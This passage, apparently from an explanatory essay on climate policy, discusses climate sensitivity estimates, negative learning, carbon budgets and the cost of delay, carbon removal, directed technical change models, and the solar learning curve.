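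The main uncertainty is in F. Burning fuel also releases aerosols, tiny particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Nobody measured them well for most of the industrial era. Forster and colleagues estimate their cooling effect at 0.4 to 1.7 watts, and F as a whole at 1.96 to 3.48 watts. The same warming implies a sensitivity of 1.9°C if F is at the high end of its range and 4.3°C if it is at the low end.

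A second problem was that different parts of the ocean have warmed at different speeds, and clouds respond to where the warming happens as well as to how much there is. Forster and colleagues expect feedbacks to become stronger over the coming decades as the pattern of warming changes. Past warming is therefore good evidence against a very low sensitivity but cannot by itself exclude a high one. Once scientists allowed for this, the historical estimates no longer conflicted with the others.

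### Combining the evidence

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) provided much of the analysis behind the narrower range. Its 25 authors calculated a single probability distribution from studies of feedbacks, the historical record and the climates of the distant past, whereas earlier reviews had judged informally that these kinds of evidence were consistent. They used climate models to work out what data each possible sensitivity would have produced, but took the strength of the feedbacks from the models only where other evidence supported it. They also asked what would have to be wrong with the evidence for sensitivity to be very low or very high.

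"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" found a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6°C and 3.9°C, and a 90% chance that it lies between 2.3°C and 4.7°C. Changing the more debatable assumptions could widen the first range to 2.3°C to 4.5°C and the second to 2.0°C to 5.7°C. All three kinds of evidence were hard to reconcile with a value below 2°C. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C was how much the planet cooled during the last ice age.

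This method depends on the lines of evidence being largely independent. Combining three equally precise estimates with unrelated errors gives an error 42% smaller than that of any one estimate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example because all three rely on the same climate models, the reduction is only 18%. Sherwood and colleagues judged the evidence to be mostly independent and tested how far shared errors could change the result.

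In the IPCC's assessment, Forster and colleagues' 90% range from the study of feedbacks alone corresponds to a sensitivity of 2.2°C to 7.7°C. Using all the evidence, they lowered the upper limit to 5°C, although they had only medium confidence in that limit. The improvement did not come from newer climate models, since the latest generation's estimates spanned a wider range than the IPCC's assessed one, and some of the most sensitive models fitted past climates poorly.

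### Disputes since 2021

Some researchers still place climate sensitivity well outside the likely range. In 2022, Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, redid Sherwood and colleagues' calculation with different statistical methods and revised data, and got about 2.2°C. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (Lewis, 2025) defends this line of work against its critics.

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2025), Hansen and Kharecha say they are more than 99% confident that sensitivity is substantially higher than 3°C. James Hansen, whose models supplied the upper bound in the Charney report, puts it at 4°C to 5°C. He and Kharecha argue that the IPCC underestimated how much aerosol cooling increased between 1970 and 2005. If they are right, F is smaller than the IPCC assumed, and the same warming implies a higher sensitivity.

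Satellite data count against the lowest estimates of climate sensitivity. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025) found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce how quickly the planet's heat surplus grew between 2001 and 2023. The trend is weaker evidence for very high sensitivity, because falling aerosol pollution and natural variability may explain part of it.

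Other work supports estimates nearer the middle. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, reexamined the ice-age evidence and got lower estimates after accounting for where the cooling had occurred. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, reached a similar conclusion from observations of how much of the world's cloud is ice. The dissenting estimates, at about 2.2°C and 4.5°C, are nearly as far apart as the ends of Charney's range, but most of the evidence lies between them.

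### How long learning should take

Slow progress was foreseeable. Charney and colleagues wrote that the oceans might delay visible warming by decades, so that people would have no warning until a considerable change in climate was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board overseeing the study, wrote in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

Millner's formula for the slow response to doubled carbon dioxide implies that a climate with a sensitivity of 4.5°C would be less than 0.2°C warmer after 50 years than one with a sensitivity of 3°C. A strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, can raise the global temperature by about 0.2°C in one year.

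In 1999, David Kelly and Charles Kolstad built an economic model in which a planner learns over time how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet. The planner starts with a belief and updates it each year by Bayes' rule, which weighs new evidence against the earlier belief according to how precise each is. Random swings in temperature obscure the warming, so the planner needs more than 90 years to learn the answer with confidence. Cutting emissions makes the wait longer, because less warming is harder to detect.

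Andrew Leach showed in 2007 that learning climate sensitivity could take even longer than Kelly and Kolstad had found. Their planner was uncertain about only one feature of the climate. Leach's planner also did not know how long natural temperature swings last, so it could not easily tell a lasting trend from a run of warm years, and learning took centuries.

Both planners learn only from the temperature record. Real scientists also have satellites, ice cores and experiments with clouds, which helps explain why the range halved after 42 years rather than 90 or more.

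The speed of learning also depends on how much people spend on it. *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity* (Cooke and Wielicki, 2018) compared the existing satellites with a proposed system that would measure temperature and clouds more accurately, and found that the new system would narrow the range for climate sensitivity much faster. A government that intends to wait for information has good reason to pay for the instruments first. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate by Chris Hope that halving the uncertainty in a measure of climate sensitivity would save about $10 trillion on average, provided that governments made the best possible use of the answer.

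### Negative learning

Research can also lead people away from the truth. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster called this negative learning in a 2008 article. One of their examples was the ozone layer. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that industrial gases called chlorofluorocarbons would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. As chemists refined their measurements, the estimate fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole over Antarctica. Reactions on icy cloud particles were destroying the ozone, and the models had left out those reactions.

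More data does not correct this kind of error. Suppose the true heating from human activity is 1.96 watts per square meter, but scientists are sure it is 2.72. The historical formula then gives them a sensitivity of 2.6°C when the true value is 4.3°C. Better thermometers would make them more confident in the wrong number. Oppenheimer and his co-authors built a Bayesian model of such mistakes and found that they could lead to bad policy and large losses.

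The IPCC's 2013 range may be a mild example. If the 2021 assessment is right, the historical estimates that led the IPCC to lower the bottom of its range back to 1.5°C were too low, and the evidence from that period made people less sure of a value near 3°C than they had been in 2007.

Negative learning weakens the case for waiting, because the option value of waiting depends on getting information worth acting on. In the earlier worked example, a government that waits and always learns the truth has an expected cost of 3, compared with 10 for acting now. If research gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, whether or not the danger is real, the expected cost of waiting rises to just over 10. The government sometimes ignores a real danger and loses 100, and more often spends 15 on a false alarm.

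### Whether a narrower range should change policy

Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, found that replacing the IPCC's 2013 range with its narrower 2021 range makes a policymaker who simply adopts the IPCC's numbers less willing to act, because very high values become less likely. But policymakers have beliefs of their own, and the narrower range can make somebody who updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule more willing to act.

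A simplified example shows why. It treats both reports as centered on 3°C, with a standard error of 1.5°C in 2013 and 0.75°C in 2021. A skeptic expects a sensitivity of 2°C, with a standard error of 1°C. The 2013 report is so imprecise that it raises the skeptic's estimate only to 2.3°C, while the 2021 report would raise the same 2°C estimate to 2.6°C. The table shows the average loss of output from the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles, using the damage formula from the 2007 version of DICE.

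| Policymaker | With the 2013 report | With the 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the IPCC's numbers | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Skeptic who updates | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The first policymaker expects less damage because extreme warming has become less likely, while the skeptic expects more because the new evidence is too precise to dismiss. Freeman and colleagues conclude that someone unpersuaded by the 2013 report may be more willing to invest in clean energy after the 2021 report, as long as that person wants accurate beliefs and is not mainly defending an existing position.

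Barnett and colleagues, including the Nobel Prize-winning economist Lars Peter Hansen, asked whether to act now or wait to learn. In their model, a planner decides how much to emit and how much to spend on research into clean technology. The planner has 144 estimates of how strongly emissions warm the planet and never learns which is right, a simplification they justify by noting that such learning "has been slow." The planner does learn which of 20 possible damage curves is right, between 1.5°C and 2.5°C of warming and most often after about 38 years. A research breakthrough could end emissions before or after the planner learns the damage curve.

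The table shows the best policy for planners who distrust their probabilities to different degrees. A distrustful planner gives extra weight to the possibilities that would do the most harm.

| Distrust of the probabilities | Research now, share of output | Emissions now, billion tonnes of carbon | Median research just before the damage is known | Research just after, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
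| None | 0.6% | 9.3 | 1.6% | 0.6–3.3% |
| Moderate | 1.4% | 9.0 | 3.1% | 0.6–6.6% |
| Strong | 3.3% | 8.5 | 5.9% | 0.4–9.5% |

All three planners start research at once and adjust it sharply after they learn which damage curve is true. They take more of a wait-and-see approach to emissions. Even strong distrust lowers initial emissions by only 9%, while it raises research spending more than fivefold. The median planner cuts emissions by a further 10% to 12% when the damage becomes known. A breakthrough would remove the threat whichever damage curve is true, so it is worth more to a planner who fears the worst. Beyond a certain point, however, more distrust reduces research spending, because the planner also begins to doubt that the research will succeed.

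Uncertainty about the climate's response to emissions hardly matters in this model. When the planner distrusts only the 144 climate estimates, initial research spending and emissions both stay within about 2% of their levels with no distrust. Doubts about when a new technology will arrive have by far the largest effect. A planner in this position would gain little by putting off research until scientists agreed on climate sensitivity, though the model is deliberately simple and its 144 estimates lack the kind of fat tail that worried Weitzman.

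## Carbon budgets and the arithmetic of delay

In 2009 three groups of scientists found that the highest temperature the planet reaches depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, and hardly at all on when they emit it. Any limit on warming therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes that limit. A carbon budget is easier to use in policy than climate sensitivity, which describes the warming reached after the oceans have fully adjusted, a process that can take centuries.

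### Warming follows the total

Allen, Frame and colleagues (2009) found in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne* that emission paths with the same total led to nearly the same peak warming. Emitting one trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would most likely cause 2°C of warming, with a range of 1.3°C to 3.9°C. People had already emitted about half that amount.

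In the same issue of *Nature*, Malte Meinshausen and colleagues estimated a 25% chance of passing 2°C if people emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050, and a 50% chance if they emitted 1,440 billion tonnes. Six weeks later, Damon Matthews and colleagues showed that the ratio of warming to total emissions stayed almost constant over time. The consequence for policy, according to the news summary *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), is that emitting more slowly does not prevent dangerous warming unless emissions eventually stop.

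In 2021 the IPCC estimated that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, each year of emissions adds about 0.018°C.

### Why the line is nearly straight

The ratio is the product of two others:

ΔT/ΔS = ΔT/ΔM × ΔM/ΔS

After a burst of emissions, the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide added to the air rises for a long time because the oceans warm slowly. Meanwhile, the share of the emitted gas still in the air falls because oceans and plants absorb it. Dietz and Venmans (2018), in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy*, explain that these changes cancel after the first five to ten years because the same mixing of surface and deep water carries both heat and carbon downward. If emissions stopped, the concentration of carbon dioxide would fall, as Susan Solomon's calculations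 showed, but the temperature would stay roughly where it was.

The ratio of warming to total emissions also changes little as carbon dioxide builds up. An extra part per million traps only half as much heat at 560 ppm as at 280 ppm. But the more carbon the oceans have absorbed, the less of the next tonne they absorb, so more of it stays in the air. These two effects also nearly cancel in climate models, although there is no obvious physical reason why they should.

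The straight line is an approximation. In almost all models, the ratio of warming to total emissions falls slightly once that total passes about 7,700 billion tonnes, roughly three times what people have emitted so far. Some models also show noticeable warming or cooling after emissions end.

### What each year of waiting costs

Suppose that 1,000 billion tonnes remain and people emit 40 billion a year. If emissions fall to zero in a straight line, they average 20 billion a year on the way down, so the decline can take 50 years. Each year at the current rate uses up as much of the budget as two years of that decline. After w years of waiting, the number of years left for the decline is

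T = 50 − 2w

| Years of waiting | Years left for the decline | Years from now until emissions reach zero | Cut needed each year, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | all 40 at once |

Waiting ten years raises the yearly cut by two-thirds, and waiting another ten triples it. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought in 1997 that the energy system needs 40 to 60 years to change. In this example, it has at least 40 years only if the decline begins within five. Under their formula for the cost of changing quickly, the total adjustment cost of a ten-year decline is five times that of a 50-year one, before discounting.

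The table is based on emissions staying flat during the wait. If they instead grow by 1.7% a year for ten years, the decline must be completed within 24 years rather than 30. If governments trim emissions by 10% over that decade, the decline can take 34 years. A gentle start allows some extra time, but much less than an immediate straight-line decline would.

It also treats the size of the budget as known. The next table shows how long the decline can take at the middle and both ends of the IPCC's range if carbon dioxide can cause another 0.45°C of warming before the world reaches its limit.

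| Years of waiting | 0.27°C per 1,000 billion tonnes | 0.45°C | 0.63°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 years | 50 years | 36 years |
| 10 | 63 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 20 | 43 years | 10 years | budget already spent |

A government that waits twenty years to learn the ratio will still have 43 years left if the ratio is favorable, but if it is unfavorable, the government will already have emitted too much to stay within the limit.

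### How much is left

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the carbon budgets that remained at the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The years in brackets show how long a straight-line decline in emissions could take from the 2025 level of about 42 billion tonnes.

| Warming limit | 50% chance of staying below | 67% chance | 83% chance |
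|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 (6 years) | 80 (4 years) | 30 (1 year) |
| 1.7°C | 500 (24 years) | 390 (19 years) | 300 (14 years) |
| 2°C | 1,050 (50 years) | 860 (41 years) | 690 (33 years) |

The 1,000-billion-tonne example is thus close to the world's real position if people accept even odds of passing 2°C. For a better chance of staying below 2°C, 9 to 17 of the 50 years are already gone.

The newest Global Carbon Budget gives similar estimates of how much more CO2 can be emitted. *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year, including 5.1 billion from deforestation and other land-use changes. Growth in emissions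 has slowed from 1.7% a year to 0.3% over the past decade, but holding emissions nearly flat still amounts to waiting, because they keep using up the budget at about the same rate.

Forster and colleagues calculate the 1.5°C budget by subtraction. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C between 2016 and 2025, and they expect changes in other pollutants to add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or about 360 billion tonnes. People emitted 213 billion of those tonnes in the second half of the decade, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost account for about 7 billion more. The remainder is about 140 billion tonnes, close to the published figure.

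The budget is a small difference between larger numbers, so a small revision to any of them can change it a lot. An error of 0.1°C changes it by about 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of emissions. The 1.5°C estimate has fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since 2020, although people emitted only about 250 billion in that time. Much of the remaining drop came from a higher estimate of the cooling that will disappear as air pollution falls. Revisions can also raise the budget. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the latest estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes despite another year of emissions, because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected.

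### Why accumulation makes delay expensive

Methane causes strong warming but stays in the air for only about 12 years on average. If people emit it at a steady rate, the amount in the air levels off once natural losses match emissions. Steady emissions of carbon dioxide, however, add more warming every year.

Suppose people could end their emissions of methane or carbon dioxide either now or ten years from now. If they wait, only about 2% of the methane emitted during the delay is still in the air forty years after they stop. The warming it caused fades somewhat more slowly, because the oceans store heat. Ten years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.18°C of warming, and nearly all of it remains after the same forty years.

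A late cut in methane can bring the temperature down to nearly the same level as an early one. Aircraft noise is an extreme case of this, since a ten-year delay adds ten years of noise but has no effect afterward. If carbon dioxide cuts start late, they have to be faster to keep the same peak temperature, or people must accept a higher peak.

In Pindyck's simple model, acting now is worth roughly $330 million more than waiting if the decay rate is half a percent a year. The warming from carbon dioxide hardly decays at all, and with a decay rate of zero the advantage rises to about $535 million.

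Methane affects the carbon budget. Forster and colleagues assume that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. The budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how far people cut methane and other pollutants.

### What the finding did to economic models

Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020) found that most economic models put far too long a delay between emissions and warming. In the version of DICE that Dietz and Venmans examined, the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide takes 40 years to peak, when it should take about ten. At a 4% discount rate, preventing a dollar of harm is worth about 20 cents today if the harm is 40 years away, and 67 cents if it is ten years away. The longer delay therefore makes the model's carbon price too low. Nordhaus and Barrage have since replaced this part of the model in DICE-2023.

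Dietz and Venmans built a model in which warming is proportional to total emissions. With their central assumptions, the best policy allows 1.7°C of warming after a century and 3.4°C eventually. Because each tonne starts causing harm almost at once and never stops, the best policy slows emissions early even if the final warming limit is high. The best carbon price starts at $44 a tonne of carbon dioxide and reaches $185 after 50 years. The model ignores the cost of replacing existing equipment early, and this omission favors a fast start. When they allowed for the future emissions of power plants already in use, warming after a century rose to 1.9°C.

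The finding also removed a 1990s argument for cutting emissions later, which was that nature has longer to absorb gas emitted early. Early emissions also fill the oceans with carbon sooner, leaving them less able to absorb later emissions. Dietz and Venmans found that this effect and the short delay between emissions and warming almost exactly cancel the benefit of the longer absorption time.

This changes how the carbon price should rise when the only aim is to meet a limit at the lowest cost. In older models, the price grew at the interest rate plus the rate at which carbon dioxide left the air. Without the reward for early emissions, it grows at the interest rate alone. If both paths reach the same price in 50 years, and the older path assumes that carbon dioxide leaves the air at 0.5% a year, today's price is 22% lower on the older path.

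The argument from the return on capital still holds, because two paths with the same total emissions lead to the same peak warming. *Cumulative Carbon Emissions and Climate Change*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, argues that today's emissions should count for much more than future ones. That goes too far if only peak warming matters, since a tonne emitted in 2050 raises the peak as much as a tonne emitted now.

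Timing matters more when damage before peak warming is counted. In Dietz and Venmans's model with a 2°C limit, a planner who ignores that damage starts with emissions 44% higher than one who includes it. Taconet (2020) found that the best carbon price is 39% higher if damage also depends on how fast the planet warms.

### Deadlines and slopes

In 2018 the IPCC reported that staying within 1.5°C would require cutting emissions by about half by 2030. Headlines turned this into a warning that the world had 12 years to avert catastrophe. In 2019 Wagner and Samaras objected in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* that the deadline was much too precise. They quoted the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who compared climate change to a slope rather than a cliff.

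Warming rises roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions, so the first 40 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted after a budget runs out add the same 0.018°C as the last 40 billion before it. Missing a target is therefore no reason to stop cutting emissions. But damage rises faster than temperature. In the 2007 DICE formula, another tenth of a degree reduces output by 0.09% at 1.5°C and by 0.14% at 2.5°C. If there are tipping points, damage would also jump at temperatures nobody can yet identify.

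Wagner and Samaras still thought the deadline was useful, because a decade is short enough to focus attention and long enough to change infrastructure. The deadline has not changed policy much so far. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, the same as the group's projections from 2021 to 2024.

### Repaying an overshoot

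The UN Environment Programme now considers warming beyond 1.5°C inevitable. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in the agency's lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. That scenario requires removing growing amounts of carbon dioxide from the air and cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, compared with the 11% to 15% that governments have pledged.

People can emit more than the carbon budget allows now if they can remove the excess later. *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions* (2023), which adds removal to a modified version of the DICE model, concludes that removal must play a very important role in the best policy. Discounting makes later removal attractive. In 2024 Katrin Sievert, Tobias Schmidt and Bjarne Steffen estimated that capturing carbon dioxide from the air with machines would cost around $350 a tonne once the industry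 reached a large scale. At a 4% return, $49 invested today would cover that cost in 50 years.

Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming that removal cools the planet as much as emissions warm it. Forster and colleagues think this assumption probably holds for a small overshoot but less so for a large one. At $350 a tonne, the removal would cost about $78 trillion, or roughly two-thirds of the world's current yearly output. Nobody is setting that money aside, so a later generation would have to pay for emissions it did not cause.

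According to the Global Carbon Project, carbon removal methods other than conventional ones such as planting trees each year offset less than 30 minutes' worth of the world's fossil emissions, or about 2 million tonnes. Removing 220 billion tonnes over 50 years would require at least 2,000 times that amount each year. New forests already absorb far more, but they absorb only about half of what permanent deforestation releases, and fires can return their carbon to the air.

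Even successful carbon removal would not undo all the harm. The IPCC estimated in 2018 that 70% to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. It also expects seas to keep rising for centuries after temperatures stop rising, because the deep ocean will continue to warm and ice sheets will continue to melt. Cooling the planet again would slow that rise, but it would not bring back extinct species, and ice sheets take far longer to regrow than to melt.

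## Solar power and the case for starting innovation early

In 2000, electricity from solar panels cost many times as much as electricity from coal. By the mid-2020s, a new solar farm was often the cheapest source of power a country could build. Either side in the argument over waiting could cite this fall in price. If panels would have become cheaper without early buyers, governments that waited could cut emissions later for far less money. But if early purchases brought the price down, it would have stayed high had everyone waited.

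Early climate models such as DICE assumed that technology improved on its own. Hémous notes in *Green Innovation* (2024) that this assumption often made the right carbon price the most important policy question. Michael Grubb objected that companies innovate where they expect a market. His point later became part of models of directed technical change, in which prices and policies influence what researchers work on.

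### Why researchers stay with fossil fuels

In the best-known of these models, from Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, an economy produces its output, Y, from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy:

Y = (Yc^((ε−1)/ε) + Yd^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

Yc and Yd are the amounts of the clean and dirty inputs. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one can replace the other. If clean energy becomes 1% cheaper relative to dirty energy, buyers increase their ratio of clean to dirty energy by about ε%.

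Scientists choose which sector to work in. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine in that sector and earns a monopoly profit on it for one period. If success is equally likely in both sectors, the expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

Πc/Πd = (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here p is the price of each input, L is the number of workers who produce it, A is the quality of the technology, and α is the share of machines in production, which the model sets at one-third. The price term favors the less advanced sector, whose product is more expensive. The other two terms favor the dirty sector as long as it is larger and more advanced, because more workers use each new machine and each improvement builds on better technology. When ε is above 1, these two effects together outweigh the price effect.

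Suppose ε is 3 and clean technology is half as good as dirty technology. Clean research then earns about 40% as much as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty technology and the gap widens. This is an example of path dependence, in which past investment tends to make further investment of the same kind cheaper or more profitable.

A subsidy that makes clean research more than two and a half times as profitable would move scientists from dirty research to clean research. Clean technology would then improve while dirty technology stood still. Once clean technology had caught up, scientists would keep working on it without a subsidy.

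In the model, a technology improves by 2% a year when all scientists work on it, so clean technology that starts half as good as dirty technology needs about 35 years to catch up. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology gets 22% better in the meantime, and catching up then takes 45 years. The ten-year delay therefore means clean technology catches up 55 years from now, twenty years later than if the government had acted immediately.

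A temporary subsidy is enough only if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes and the environment is not already too damaged. With α at one-third, ε must be at least 1.5. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after all research has become clean, so policy has to be permanent. If ε is below 1, the economy can avoid disaster only if it stops growing. In the 2011 working-paper version of *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues associated the need for permanent policy with Stern and Al Gore, and the end of growth with Greenpeace.

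The best policy in the model combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax. The tax reduces emissions now, while the subsidy changes what scientists work on. With ε at 10 and Nordhaus's pure rate of time preference, a government that used only a tax would need an initial tax 40 times as high as under the combined policy.

### What delay costs in the model

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much worse off people would be if the subsidy and the tax were delayed. The table shows this loss as the percentage of consumption that people would have to give up in every period to be made as badly off as they would be by the delay.

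| Delay | ε = 10, ρ = 0.1% (Stern) | ε = 10, ρ = 1.5% (Nordhaus) | ε = 3, ρ = 0.1% (Stern) | ε = 3, ρ = 1.5% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

With ε at 10, under either Stern's or Nordhaus's ρ, the best policy is to move all research to clean technology immediately, but the choice of ρ changes the cost of a ten-year delay by a factor of twelve. With ε at 3 and Nordhaus's ρ, delay costs almost nothing because the best policy is to wait about 50 years before redirecting research. Temperatures then keep rising for some 300 years and come close to the 6°C rise that counts as a disaster in the model.

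Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011) disputed these results in a comment on *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* before the article appeared in print. They ran the model themselves and found that redirecting research was expensive even with ε at 10. Growth fell from 2% to 0.5% a year in the first decade, and the slowdown lasted forty years.

They also thought both values of ε were far too high. By their calculation, an ε of 3 means that a 1% rise in the price of fossil energy reduces its use by about 1.5%, and an ε of 10 means a fall of 2.4%. Studies of gasoline find a fall of only 0.3% to 0.6%. The critics concluded that ε is below 1. With ε at 0.5, controlling warming in the model required ending growth, and the carbon tax rose from $350 to $1,000 a tonne within thirty years.

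Evidence from gasoline probably understates how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy in the long run, because drivers had few alternatives at the time of the studies. An ε below 1 is also puzzling, as Hourcade and colleagues acknowledged, because it would make clean research more profitable than dirty research even without a subsidy, yet most research had gone into fossil fuels. In 2017 Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte used data from 26 countries to estimate ε at about 2 for electricity generation and nearly 3 for other industries. These values are high enough for a temporary subsidy to work in the model, but they make the delay costs for ε = 3 more relevant than those for ε = 10.

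The critics' objection to the model's climate is harder to answer. Warming in the model can fall from 1.5°C above the preindustrial level to zero in eighty years, because the model assumes that nature removes carbon dioxide much faster than it does. When Hourcade and colleagues let a quarter of each tonne stay in the air forever, the carbon tax never fell to zero, so policy had to be permanent. Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne conclude in *Modelling the redirection of technical change*, the published version of their critique, that such an aggregated model cannot support the claim that research subsidies make ambitious climate policy cheap. Their objections weaken the model's case for low costs more than its explanation of why researchers stay with the leading technology.

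### Evidence from car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested that account on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They counted patents filed by 3,412 companies and individuals between 1986 and 2005, classifying those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they used only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

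Fuel taxes differ between countries, and carmakers depend on different markets. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, weighted by where it had sought patents before 1986. A tax increase in Germany, for example, affected Volkswagen's calculated price more than Toyota's. This let them compare companies in the same year instead of relying on worldwide trends.

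A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. A company with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents filed 5.6% more dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. A company also filed 2.7% more clean patents if other companies in the countries where its inventors worked had 10% more clean patents.

These effects imply that, with fuel prices held at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge would not have overtaken the dirty stock until well after 2030. A permanent 40% price increase would have brought the date forward to 2020. Path dependence strengthened the effect of the higher price, because each clean patent led to more.

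Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect of public research subsidies, which counts against part of the policy that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. But Aghion and colleagues' data end before China and Europe began their large electric car programs.

Studies of other products also find that innovation follows prices. Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found that air conditioners mostly became cheaper while energy prices were stable, but became more efficient after oil prices jumped. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022), a review of such research, describes the evidence as ample. Prices also affect energy use directly. *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy with Directed Technical Change* (Jo, 2021) found that changing prices did more than technical change to raise the share of clean energy in France.

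### The solar learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building a plane fell by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. The same pattern, now called Wright's law or a learning curve, fits solar panels:

C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

Here C is the cost of a panel, X is the total number produced so far, and C₀ and X₀ are their starting values. The learning rate, which is the fall in cost with each doubling of X, is 1 − 2^(−b). For solar panels it has been about 20%, which makes b about 0.32. After adjusting for inflation, the price fell from about $106 a watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019.

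A rival rule, a general form of Moore's law, holds that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, however much people buy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two rules have forecast costs about equally well. They are hard to tell apart while production grows at a steady rate. Solar generation grew by an average of 44% a year for three decades. If total panel production grows at that rate, a 20% learning rate lowers the cost by 11% a year, the same result as Moore's law with an annual fall of 11%.

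The rules give very different answers about waiting. The next table shows what a panel that costs $100 today would cost in ten years.

| Growth in total production | Cost falls 11% a year regardless | Cost falls 20% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 44% a year | $31 | $31 |
| 10% a year | $31 | $74 |
| None | $31 | $100 |

If costs fall with time alone, a government can wait ten years and save more than two-thirds of the price. But if costs fall only with production, they won't fall when every country waits, so one country can save by waiting only if others keep buying.

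Official forecasts missed most of the fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections for that period, made by nine groups that build integrated assessment models. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. After ten years, costs would be 77% of their original level at the average projected rate and 20% at the actual rate. The International Energy Agency also projected costs that were too high.

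Many of the models included Wright's law, but their builders also limited how fast solar power could grow and set a minimum for its cost. Without such limits, a model that accounts for future cost declines may project clean energy growing faster than any real economy could build it. However, actual costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimum. A forecast made in 2010 with Wright's law alone came much closer to the 2020 cost.

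### Who paid for cheap panels

Germany created much of the early market. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents for every kilowatt-hour they produced over the next 20 years, many times the market price of electricity. In 2010 Germans installed more than 40% of the world's new solar capacity. Consumers paid for renewable power subsidies through a surcharge on their electricity bills. The surcharge peaked in 2017 at nearly 7 cents a kilowatt-hour.

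The subsidy was an extremely expensive way to cut emissions in 2000. If a kilowatt-hour of conventional power was worth 5 cents and released 0.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the subsidy cost about €650 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. The best carbon price for 2010 in the 2007 version of DICE was only $9 per tonne. A government that compared only these two figures would have bought no panels, so the case for buying them rested on how the purchases would affect later panel prices.

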